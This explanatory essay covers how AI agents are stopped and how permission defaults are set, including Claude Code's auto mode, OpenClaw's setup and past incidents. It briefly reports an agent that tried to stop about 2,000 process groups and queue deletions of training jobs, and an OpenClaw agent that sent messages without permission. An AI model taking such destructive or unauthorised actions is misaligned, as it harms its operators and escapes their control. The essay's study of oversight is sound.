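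The database collects things that went wrong, so the 80 per cent figure isn't the failure rate of off switches. If a manager pauses her agent before it pays a forged invoice, the case will probably never be recorded. Many of the harms were also over too quickly to interrupt, and withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. When a security robot knocked into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016, the incident counted as unstopped even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

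Perez's reasons for the missing stops are more informative but less certain. In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. He judged that 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible only about 60 per cent of the time before he resolved the differences. His rules also classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which accounts for some of the difference between 506 and 126.

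The pattern reverses for systems that act over several steps with little supervision. Among 35 incidents involving such systems where a stop was possible but absent, technology was the missing element in 30. That supports building the switch before deploying an agent. But 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so these incidents are weak evidence about bookkeeping.

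### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty sets of rules for AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Three of these apply to a system in operation, while the others mostly apply to a service or a customer's use of it. California's law, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

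Vietnam's law has the clearest division of responsibility. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also require a suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no dedicated institution supports this power. None of the seven fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

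Perez found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI deal with delaying development or withholding a release, but none provides for halting a model that is already running.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would go furthest. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran. It went to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection and had not become law by early October. The bill would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a defined type of incident, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its records.

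The bill's four measures improve on a single switch, because an official could suspend one dangerous use without shutting everyone out. But Perez notes that the bill doesn't say in what order to apply them or cover the servers that agents run on. It also wouldn't help the bookkeeping company on the morning of the forged invoices, since it concerns large developers and national incidents.

Two California bills took different approaches, and both failed. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The PAUSE Act would have made companion chatbots stop talking to a user who showed repeated signs of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Because a chatbot that suddenly goes silent might itself harm someone in distress, the bill also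 barred the operator from describing the pause as a punishment.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Stopping a system also has drawbacks, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5.

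Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier to block the method, restored access in stages, and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

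It is hard to say whether the stop was justified, because outsiders don't know what the government feared or what would have happened otherwise. A broad stop can be reasonable when people don't yet know how far a weakness extends. But much of the disruption happened because Anthropic had no narrower option. If it had been able to suspend access by country or nationality, or already had a way to block that one method, most customers could have kept working.

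A company that uses an agent also has to plan for stops it didn't order. If the bookkeeping agent had been running on Fable 5 on 12 June, its model would have become unavailable, perhaps halfway through a payment run. The harness should treat that as an abrupt stop, work out which payments went through, and give the rest to the manager. Switching automatically to another model may be fine for reading invoices, but somebody should test whether the replacement follows the same rules before it handles payments.

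### Should shutdown be the last resort?

Fully shutting down a service that many people depend on should usually be a last resort, but pausing a system should not be.

The manager has to decide whether to stop the agent now or investigate first. Let *q* be the chance that the alert is real, *h* the harm per hour if it is, *t* the hours she would spend investigating, and *S* the cost of the stop. If the alert is real, she will have to stop the agent eventually, so stopping now costs her nothing extra and prevents *h* × *t* of harm. If it is false, she has wasted *S*. She should stop first whenever

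*q* × *h* × *t* > (1 − *q*) × *S*.

If forged invoices are going out as fast as in the earlier example, half an hour of investigating would cost £12,600. If a pause costs £40 in lost time, she should pause whenever the chance that the alert is real is above about 1 in 300. If a full shutdown costs £3,000 in late fees and manual work, she should shut down before investigating only when that chance is above about 19 per cent.

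So the company should make its mildest effective stop as quick and undisruptive as possible. A pause that takes one click and loses no work is worth using even on a weak suspicion, provided that it actually stops payments. If the manager suspects that somebody has stolen the credentials, she should revoke them despite the disruption, because pausing the agent won't stop the thief.

### Practising the stop

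People often don't use a stop even when they have one, and training alone may not fix this. Perez cites a 2017 aviation study which found that pilots break off only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, even though the rules require it. Pilots are highly trained and have a clear procedure, but breaking off means admitting that the landing has gone wrong when it might still work out.

Reminders to use an off switch may help. After the escalator death near Boston that Perez describes, the transit authority ran a campaign telling people to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. This is a single comparison, and the death had been in the news, so the campaign may not be the only reason somebody pressed the button.

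For an office, a written trigger is probably the most useful reminder. "Pause payments if two suppliers change their bank details on the same day" requires less judgment from the manager than "pause payments if something seems wrong". It also protects her from blame if the alert is false, because she followed the rule.

The company should then rehearse the whole sequence before the agent handles real money, and again after every change to the harness. It could set up a few pretend suppliers whose accounts belong to the company, queue some £1 payments to them, and start a run. Somebody then announces, without warning, that the agent is misbehaving. The company records how long it takes to block the first tool call, how many payments go out, and whether anything starts again overnight.

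At least one drill should happen while the manager is on holiday. Her deputy may find that the off switch requires a code from the manager's phone, or that nobody else knows which company runs the server. The drill should also include a restart, because staff under pressure to pay suppliers may skip the checks. If the midnight job starts and sends £1 to a pretend supplier, the company learns what to fix without losing any money.

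## Why the default setting matters

An approval step protects only the people who have it switched on. The argument for human approval by default therefore assumes that most users will keep the default. Research on other defaults mostly supports this assumption. But by mid-2026 most users of Claude Code had loosened its permission prompts in some way, and in August Anthropic changed the default.

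### Organ donors and word processors

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and another to a state where people were donors unless they refused. A third group had to choose with no default. The share who agreed to donate was 42 per cent when people had to opt in, 82 per cent when they had to opt out, and 79 per cent when there was no default. Most people seem to have been willing to donate, but the opt-in default kept many of them from agreeing.

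Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four opt-in countries, between 4 and 28 per cent of people counted as consenting, while in seven opt-out countries the figure was between 86 and almost 100 per cent. But an opt-out law counts people as consenting even if they have never thought about donation, and doctors often ask the family anyway. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out law increased actual donations by only about 16 per cent. A default can likewise keep an approval prompt on the screen without making anybody read it.

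*When and why defaults influence decisions*, a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. An effect of that size would, by a common conversion, raise the share of people choosing the default option from 35 to about 65 per cent. The results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. The average may also be too high. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large collection of studies on nudges of all kinds and found little average effect after correcting for unpublished results.

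Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three explanations for why defaults work:

- Effort: changing a setting takes time and thought.
- Implied advice: people assume that whoever chose the default was recommending it.
- The feeling of already having the thing: people treat the default as theirs, so giving it up feels like a loss.

They found larger effects where a default worked through implied advice or the feeling of ownership.

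People can read advice into a default when nobody meant to give any. The usability researcher Jared Spool collected settings files from users of Microsoft Word and reported in 2011 that fewer than 5 per cent had changed anything. Automatic saving was off by default, and users told him they assumed Microsoft had a good reason. But a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder because nobody had told him what to put there. Programmers and designers, however, often changed many settings. This is an anecdote rather than a controlled study, but it fits what happened with Claude Code, a tool for programmers.

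### Two old principles of computer security

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sets out eight design principles, two of which conflict here.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant somebody access, that person complains and the designer fixes it. If the system allows everything except what a list forbids, a forgotten entry lets somebody in, and nobody may notice.

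The principle of psychological acceptability is that protection has to be easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly. Even a strong lock fails this test if people prop the door open.

Claude Code's original default was fail-safe. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 launch post, called it "purposefully conservative" because it asked about every file write and shell command. If Anthropic forgot to mark a command as harmless, the user got an unnecessary prompt and noticed it straight away.

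Auto mode works more like a list of forbidden actions. If a rule is missing or the classifier misjudges an action, the action runs and quite possibly nobody notices. But when Anthropic's server is reviewing actions and returns no verdict on one, Claude Code fails safely by denying it, according to the company's documentation.

The strictest mode, "dontAsk", refuses any action that would normally require asking the user for permission, unless the user approved it in advance. Anthropic suggests it for automated pipelines, where a developer can list the necessary commands beforehand, but it would probably be maddening for everyday programming.

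### How users left the old default

Anthropic published these figures when it announced the change:

| What Anthropic measured | Share | Why it may overstate the loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% | The rule may cover one harmless command, such as running tests |
| Users who had used bypass mode, which turns off permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | A single click counts |
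| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% | People who use Claude Code constantly count many times |

Many of the written rules were much broader than that. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users, in which case almost everybody who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half did. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

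The session figure is harder to interpret. If a tenth of users always skip the checks and each run three times as many sessions as any other user, they alone account for 25 per cent of sessions.

So the premise fails for Claude Code if it means that most users never touch the setting. It may still hold in a weaker form, because three-quarters of sessions did not start in bypass mode, and we don't know how many people would have turned prompts on if they had been off by default. Figures on how many users went back to manual approval after August would help answer that.

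Defaults usually stick partly because changing them takes effort, but keeping this one took more. An organ donor does nothing to remain a donor, while someone who keeps permission prompts has to answer them all day. If she answers 60 prompts a day at five seconds each, they take five minutes, and turning them off takes perhaps one. She also doesn't need to look for the setting, because "don't ask again" is on the prompt itself. The command for bypassing the checks is called "--dangerously-skip-permissions", which implies that people should keep the checks on, but people still started a quarter of sessions in that mode.

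If the office manager's bookkeeping agent asks only about payments, she answers perhaps 40 prompts a month at thirty seconds each, or twenty minutes in total, so she has much less reason to switch the prompts off. This suggests that a default covering only high-stakes actions would stay on longer than one covering everything, though the Claude Code figures don't test that directly.

### Approval habits and experience

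In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its agents. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step (being in the loop, in this report's terms) to watching the agent and stepping in when they need to (being on the loop).

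That interpretation is reasonable and fairly reassuring, but the figures also fit a gloomier one. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs, with more chances to interrupt in each turn, so a higher interruption rate per turn doesn't prove that they are paying closer attention. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and it's hard to believe that many people watched them from start to finish. Interrupting also doesn't help once the agent has taken an action that nobody can undo.

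The default seems to matter most for beginners, who are more likely to use it and less likely to know which commands are dangerous. Since August, beginners have started in auto mode. This gives them a check that doesn't depend on their knowledge, but less practice at judging what the agent does, a skill they may need if they one day have to review a change to a live system.

### A strict default that people abandon

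The protection a default provides depends on how many people keep it and how well it works for them. Let *k* be the share of dangerous actions that arise while the default is on, and *r* the share of those it catches. If people who turn it off have no other check, the default catches *k* × *r* of all dangerous actions.

A default that asks for approval less often can protect people far better. Suppose, using invented figures, that one bookkeeping product asks for approval of every tool call. Customers who leave the prompts on grow careless and catch 20 per cent of wrong payments, and 60 per cent of wrong payments happen at companies that have turned the prompts off. The default then catches 0.4 × 20 = 8 per cent of all wrong payments. A rival product asks only about payments. Customers who leave its prompts on catch half of the wrong payments, and only 10 per cent of wrong payments happen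 where the prompts are off, so its default catches 0.9 × 50 = 45 per cent.

A strict default can stop more wrong payments than a looser one, even if some people turn it off. If it covers half the wrong payments and catches 90 per cent of those, it stops 45 per cent of the total. A loose default that everybody keeps, but that catches only 40 per cent, stops fewer.

The alternatives to a default setting also matter. Anthropic explained that before auto mode, Claude Code users who were tired of prompts could use a sandbox, which was safe but needed configuring for each new capability, or turn off every prompt. Many chose the second option, which left them with no check at all. Auto mode gave them a better option, and Anthropic could have added it while keeping manual approval as the default.

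Its own data strongly support going further. Suppose that 75 per cent of dangerous commands came up outside bypass mode, matching the share of sessions outside that mode, and that users caught 13.6 per cent of those, the same rate as the paid testers. The old default would then have stopped about 10 per cent of all dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent in the same experiment, so it would stop more than the old default even if users had switched it off before seven in eight dangerous commands came up.

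This calculation depends on reviewers performing as badly as the testers did, and on the classifier doing as well on real work as it did on planted commands. The classifier did much worse when researchers tried it on vague requests. A programmer who reads every prompt about her own database may well be worse off under the new default. The best argument for it is that it covers people who approve everything without reading and would never have chosen it themselves, while still letting her opt out.

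Microsoft faced a similar choice with Windows Vista, which from 2007 asked for confirmation before a program changed the system. Microsoft's engineers wrote in 2008 that users approved about 89 per cent of these prompts, and worried that users were answering out of habit. Windows 7 had a looser default, with no prompt when users changed Windows' own settings. While it was still in testing, bloggers showed that a malicious program could imitate the user's keystrokes and turn the prompts off completely. Microsoft then made Windows ask for confirmation before that change.

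A system with a looser default therefore has to protect the setting itself. Claude Code has some protection. Auto mode's classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own interface, and a project's shared settings file can't put a session into auto mode or bypass mode. If it could, anyone who downloaded a stranger's project might also get the stranger's choice of permissions.

### The change of August 2026

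Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that it took effect a week later. The wider history, from Anthropic's announcements and Anthropic's changelog, looks like this:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode became available as a research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | It became available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | It became the default for new sessions on the individual Pro and Max plans and on the Team plan |
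| 28 September | It became the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a programming editor, on every plan and provider |
| 29 September | It became the default for some runs with nobody present |
| 16 October | Anthropic reversed the 29 September change |
| 22 October | Anthropic said it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, on Pro, Max and Team plans |

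Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through a cloud provider were exempt for about the first six weeks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that the exemption was meant to give administrators time to evaluate the feature. Organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

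Anthropic notified users who had never chosen a default and started their new sessions in auto mode. Users who had chosen another default could get a one-time question about switching, and they kept their setting if they declined. Defaults set by an employer did not change.

A user can return to manual approval for one session by pressing Shift+Tab, or for every session by changing "defaultMode" in her settings file. Confusingly, the value for manual mode is still "default". In manual mode, she will keep seeing prompts for shell commands that can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Administrators can fix the starting mode for a whole organisation or disable auto mode altogether.

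The reversal on 16 October applied to runs started by a script, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. These now start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval but doesn't have it. No reason is given in the changelog, but the change is consistent with the fail-safe principle. A developer will quickly notice if a script stops working, but may not notice as quickly if it deletes something.

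The extension to other apps rests on weaker evidence. Anthropic notes that the data in its August post are specifically for Claude Code, and other Claude apps do different work. Since July, for instance, Claude has been able to send email through Microsoft 365 if an administrator allows it, and an email to the wrong person is harder to undo than most code edits. Users of these apps are also less likely to be programmers, so they may be more likely to leave the settings alone, as Spool's Word users did. The default therefore probably matters more in these apps than in Claude Code.

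Anthropic announced this extension in a note at the top of its August post, but its *Release notes* for the Claude apps had no entry for it by 12 November. According to Anthropic's guide, the apps that offer a choice have a menu beside the chat box with options for manual approval, automatic approval and no approval.

### Who should choose the default?

Vonk moved all his own work to auto mode in June, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) he considers the August change of default a different matter, because a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". He knew what auto mode did when he switched it on, and any damage was his responsibility, but somebody has to take that responsibility for the people who never chose the setting.

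The maker is the obvious candidate to choose the default. Anthropic can measure how millions of prompts turn out, which no customer can do. Anthropic staff also told Willison that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode, so the company uses the setting it gives customers. But the maker benefits when its agent works for longer without stopping, and somebody else usually bears the loss when the agent deletes the wrong thing. The maker can also change the default in a routine update, as Anthropic did between 29 September and 16 October.

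An employer knows which systems matter and pays for the damage, but some employers had been relying on Anthropic's default without choosing it. Hightower (2026) pointed out that a written control that read "the developer approves each action" stopped being true of new sessions on 14 August unless somebody had locked in the old setting. The employer's policy hadn't changed, and an auditor might not discover the problem for months.

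The user knows best what she wants done, and she should be able to ask for more checks than her employer requires. But she shouldn't decide alone to have fewer. Skipping checks saves her time, while colleagues or customers may suffer the harm, and she may make the decision by clicking "don't ask again" when she is under pressure.

A regulator can't sensibly pick a permission mode for every product, but it can set a minimum. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation already does this for personal data, requiring an organisation's default settings to limit its use of the data to what each purpose requires. A comparable rule for agents could require a person's approval for payments to new recipients unless the customer has explicitly chosen otherwise. But such a rule could preserve a prompt that nobody reads, even when a better check becomes available.

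I think the maker should choose the default for routine actions, and employers should be able to tighten and lock it. For high-stakes actions, nobody should lose human approval because of an update they didn't notice. Anthropic asked people who had chosen a setting whether they wanted to change it. It could have asked everyone else too, since the group with no default in Johnson and Goldstein's study shows that people can answer when they have to. Even those who clicked through the question would at least have seen it.

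Auto mode partly implements human approval for high-stakes actions. By default, it blocks changes to live systems, and the user can usually clear a block by naming the specific action. This is closer to human approval than a notice at the top of a session, but the user approves a description of the action rather than the exact command, and the classifier determines whether the two match.

The bookkeeping company doesn't have to wait for anyone to settle this. The manager can store her rule that payments need approval in a place where neither the agent nor an update will change it, and check after each update that the agent still stops and asks for approval.

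## What safe defaults cost in speed and in the first session

The bookkeeping company has to store its own payment rule because the product may not include one, and the maker has a commercial reason to leave it out. A new user's first session, from opening the product to the first useful result, can determine whether she comes back. An agent that starts by asking questions looks slower and less clever than one that starts with finished work.

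Small losses at each step add up. If every question before the first result drives away 5 per cent of the remaining users, ten questions drive away about 40 per cent. The 5 per cent is a made-up figure, because makers of agents rarely publish the real one. Some of the nearest public evidence comes from online shops. In the Baymard Institute's surveys of American shoppers, roughly a fifth of those who had recently abandoned a purchase blamed a long or complicated checkout. But people don't always know why they gave up, and first-time users of an agent, unlike shoppers, often don't know what they will get at the end.

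### A sales agent that began with setup

Microsoft's *Designing the first five minutes* describes research in which people tried, for the first time, a sales agent that drafts and sends personalised emails to potential customers. Participants had to give the agent sources of information, configure it and run simulations in a chat window before it showed them anything.

The researchers observed that sales managers struggled to stay motivated when they had to supply several sources before seeing any output. The managers expected messages tailored to their customers but resisted the long setup this required. Microsoft advises makers to have the agent produce a rough draft from very little information, then ask for more once the user can see what it would improve.

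Microsoft doesn't report the number of participants or a drop-off rate, and it doesn't describe a comparison with people who saw a draft first. Its design advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how many customers a product loses by asking a question.

The account also gives little evidence against approval steps. People got tired of configuring the agent before they saw a result, but nobody in the account complains about approving an email before it goes out. A rough draft harms nobody, so an agent can show one in the first minute and still wait for permission to send it. One finding supports oversight. When the agent gave no sign of what it was doing during a simulation, people repeated their requests because they couldn't tell whether it had understood. A plain status line such as "drafting outreach" reassures a new user and makes the agent easier to watch.

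### OpenClaw's one question

When OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, its creator, Peter Steinberger, warned that "most non-techies should not install this". In July, the project was following a plan for a new setup process, *Onboarding redesign*, which starts with a non-technical user opening the app. A single conversational guide finds an AI model she can use, sets everything up and creates her agent. The plan sums this up as "Magic by default, one consent boundary, no dead ends".

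Setup starts by asking how much access she wants to give. If she picks "Full access", which the plan recommends, the setup program silently searches her computer for AI services and for memories that other assistants have saved. If she picks "Ask first", it doesn't search until she explicitly agrees, and she can also set everything up by hand. "Full access" covers what the setup program may look for and doesn't determine whether the agent may run commands without approval.

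After that question, the program mostly shows her its choices and lets her undo them. This works well for settings such as the agent's name, where a wrong choice takes a few seconds to fix. It works less well for privacy. The plan includes a scan of the apps on her computer, which she learns about from a progress line while the scan is running. A model then matches the apps to plugins. If that model runs on another company's servers, the list of apps has already left her computer by the time she reads the results, and she can't undo that.

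The plan listed two of its seven phases as under review and the others as future work, so the releases that shipped matter more. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) confirms that version 2026.8.1 simplified installation. OpenClaw said it had moved configuration out of the initial setup so that people could start their first conversation sooner. The release also added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register. The next month, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* release notes described a quick setup that could open its web dashboard "after one choice".

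By late November, according to OpenClaw's *Onboarding (CLI)*, new users chose between "Quick start" and "Custom setup". Quick start shows one line pointing to the security guide, records that the user has acknowledged the risks, and selects full access. Custom setup shows the full warning, asks the user to confirm it, and lets them choose the level of access. Most newcomers will probably take Quick start, so they won't be asked the one consent question in the July plan.

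Quick start is more cautious than the July plan in some ways. It skips the import of memories and the app recommendations, and the user has to pick an AI provider before the program tests one or saves any credentials. (The separate OpenClaw *CLI setup reference* describes Quick start as skipping that confirmation, so the two pages disagree.)

Another default became looser with less publicity. A May copy of OpenClaw's *Onboarding (macOS app)* says new local installations got a "coding" set of tools, to avoid forcing the unrestricted set on everyone. By November, local setup selected the "full" set if the user had not chosen one, even when rerunning setup. Command approval is a separate setting, and it was also permissive by default.

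OpenClaw kept other defaults strict. In its quick setups, the agent accepts connections only from the user's own computer, the program generates a secret that other software needs to connect, and strangers can't give the agent orders just by messaging it. Most of these protections don't require a newcomer to answer extra questions. OpenClaw relaxed the protections that would have interrupted her, such as asking what the agent may do.

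### OpenClaw on the open internet

OpenClaw's early months show that when people want a product to work immediately, many copies can end up reachable from the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 such copies on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 soon afterwards. SecurityScorecard's count then passed 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026).

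The later figures vary widely. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, repeats reports of about 500,000 in late March, of which more than 15,000 were open to known attacks. longform.social gives a Censys figure of 63,070 for 31 March and attributes such differences to timing and method. The safest conclusion is that tens of thousands of people had put an agent with access to their accounts where strangers could find it.

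It isn't clear how much the default was to blame. Techzine reports SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw listened on every network connection by default, including the public internet. Censys says OpenClaw listened only locally by default, and that most of the copies it found still required a secret token.

Cruz's account helps explain both findings. During setup, users chose where OpenClaw should accept connections. People wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so many put it on a rented server and chose the open option. An error then blocked them, but the message named the setting that would remove the block, and many switched it on. OpenClaw still required a password or token, but accepted the single letter "a". Versions from before the project was renamed OpenClaw could run without a password, and people were still installing some of them in February.

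OpenClaw users changed the strict default because it blocked remote access, the product's main attraction. A private network would have given them remote access safely, but it took more effort to set up than changing one line. If OpenClaw had offered to set up the private network itself, fewer people would have needed the dangerous setting.

An exposed agent hasn't necessarily been hijacked. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 exposed copies it found to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't show that OpenClaw caused those breaches. There are some reports of direct harm. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of OpenClaw security reports, quotes a user whose agent sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Access problems, including permissive defaults, made up 35.3 per cent of the weaknesses classified in the study. That is a share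 of reported problems, so it doesn't measure how likely a new user is to have one.

Some of the looser defaults remain. OpenClaw warned in a later upgrade note that if the owner had left certain settings blank, agents sharing an installation could now read each other's conversations, including conversations with other users.

### MongoDB and the 2017 ransom attacks

MongoDB's developers faced the same choice a decade earlier with their database program. A programmer could install it and store data within minutes, partly because it didn't require a password by default. Early versions also accepted connections from any network. These defaults did no harm on a laptop, but on a server with no firewall they let anyone read or delete the data.

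In 2014 MongoDB changed its main Linux packages to accept only local connections. But other downloads kept the open setting, and updating the packages did not protect servers already running. In late December 2016 the security researcher Victor Gevers noticed somebody emptying open databases and leaving a demand for 0.2 bitcoin, then worth about $200. By the second week of January, Gevers and a colleague, Niall Merrigan, had counted more than 27,000 victims. Some owners paid and got nothing back, because the attackers had often deleted the data without copying it. Another wave of attacks in September hit about 26,000 more. At the end of 2017, version 3.6 made local-only connections the default everywhere.

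The losses fell mostly on MongoDB's users, while the company did well. It went public in October 2017, between the second wave and the new default, and raised $192 million. It reported more than 30 million downloads in its prospectus, though nobody can say how many of those were due to the easy installation.

MongoDB's later history suggests that a strict default needn't ruin a product. Its hosted service, Atlas, requires a login and accepts connections only from addresses the customer has listed. By early 2025, Atlas was bringing in about 70 per cent of the company's revenue. Customers pay for Atlas because somebody else runs the servers, so this doesn't show that they like the restrictions, only that the restrictions didn't drive them away.

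### Windows Recall

Microsoft's permissive default for Recall hurt the company before it hurt any customer. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, which would take a picture of the user's screen every few seconds so that she could search for anything she had seen. It was to be the main feature of a new line of laptops due on 18 June, and Microsoft planned to turn it on by default.

Security researchers who tried an early version found that Recall kept the text from those pictures in an ordinary database, which malicious software could copy. One of them published a tool that copied it. On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless users turned it on during setup, and that they would have to prove their identity before viewing their history. A week later it withdrew the feature from the launch. Recall reached the general public on 25 April 2025, ten months late.

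Microsoft therefore lost the main attraction of its launch, and some trust as well. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall by default from capturing its windows. But Microsoft got a safer design and avoided the kind of mass theft that MongoDB's users suffered. It hasn't published how many people switch Recall on, so outsiders can't tell how much making it opt-in reduced its use.

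Makers have much more reason to fix a default if it embarrasses them before they start selling the product. Outsiders examined Recall before it shipped, but most of MongoDB's exposed databases belonged to people who didn't know they had a problem until they saw a ransom note.

An example with invented numbers shows why a maker might prefer permissive defaults. Suppose 10,000 people try a bookkeeping agent. A permissive version keeps 5,000 of them as customers and a careful version keeps 4,500. If each customer is worth £300 to the maker, the permissive version earns it an extra £150,000. Now suppose one in 1,000 of the people who try the permissive version loses £60,000 to a mistake or a fraud, and the careful version would prevent nearly all of these losses. Those ten people lose £600,000 in total, four times the maker's extra earnings, but the maker still profits from choosing the permissive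 version unless it has to cover more than a quarter of the losses.

### How much speed approval costs

Approvals also slow people down after the first session. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25 per cent more pull requests.

Anthropic doesn't describe its method or say exactly whom it compared auto mode users with. If the comparison is with colleagues who kept manual approval, self-selection could explain some or all of the gap, because auto mode was opt-in at the time. For example, enthusiasts might produce ten pull requests a week and everyone else five, whichever mode they use. If 60 per cent of the auto mode group and 28 per cent of the manual group are enthusiasts, the groups average 8 and 6.4 pull requests a week. The auto mode group is then 25 per cent ahead even though the mode has no effect.

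Comparing the same people before and after they switched to auto mode would be better, but they may have switched because they had a big project to finish. A fairer test would use the period after 14 August, when Team customers had auto mode by default but Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could check whether output rose faster on Team plans during that period.

Fewer stops for approval would probably still speed up work, mostly by reducing the time an agent waits for someone to notice a prompt. Answering prompts for five minutes a day takes up only about 1 per cent of a working day. But if a job takes an hour of work and stops twelve times, and the programmer takes five minutes to notice each prompt, the job takes two hours. If the agent asks all its questions together at the end, the job takes 65 minutes. Adobe and Nuro, two of the customers that Anthropic describes, use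 auto mode in this way, letting agents work unattended and then having people review the finished pull requests.

That also shows a weakness in counting pull requests. Someone has to read the extra ones, and a company gains little if they wait in a queue or contain more mistakes. Longer unattended runs can also do more damage. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode blocked the commands, but a smaller task would have put less at risk.

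The 25 per cent figure compares auto mode with a product that asked about nearly every command. The approval principle requires a person's approval only for high-stakes actions, so the figure is the wrong comparison for it. The bookkeeping manager spends about twenty minutes a month approving 40 payments. If she approves them the next morning, the suppliers wait a few more hours for payment on invoices that probably gave the company 30 days to pay. A trader whose agent buys shares at a moving price could lose far more from the same delay, and would have a better case for setting limits in advance.

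Makers can also lower the price of checking, and people are less likely to switch off a check that is free. Auto mode's classifier uses a little extra computing for each tool call. When Anthropic announced the new default, it stopped charging Pro, Max and Team customers for that computing.

### Designs that ease the conflict

Much of the conflict between safe defaults and a fast first session disappears if the agent's first task can't do much harm. A bookkeeping agent, for example, can start with permission only to read invoices. It can then find a duplicate bill or list what is due on Friday without approval prompts. The company still has to trust the agent with private documents, and a forged invoice could contain instructions to leak them. The harness should therefore also stop the agent from sending messages or opening arbitrary web addresses.

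With sample data, the manager sees a result even sooner. She can watch a whole payment run for a made-up company with a dozen invoices before she connects anything. But the maker will naturally choose tidy invoices, and a smooth demonstration can make people overconfident, as happened to Summer Yue after weeks with a small test inbox.

Drafts and dry runs let the agent do nearly all of the job. In a dry run, the harness carries out every step except the last and shows what would have happened. A dry run of a UK payment, for instance, could catch a changed account number before any money moves, because banks there can tell the payer whether the name she typed matches the account.

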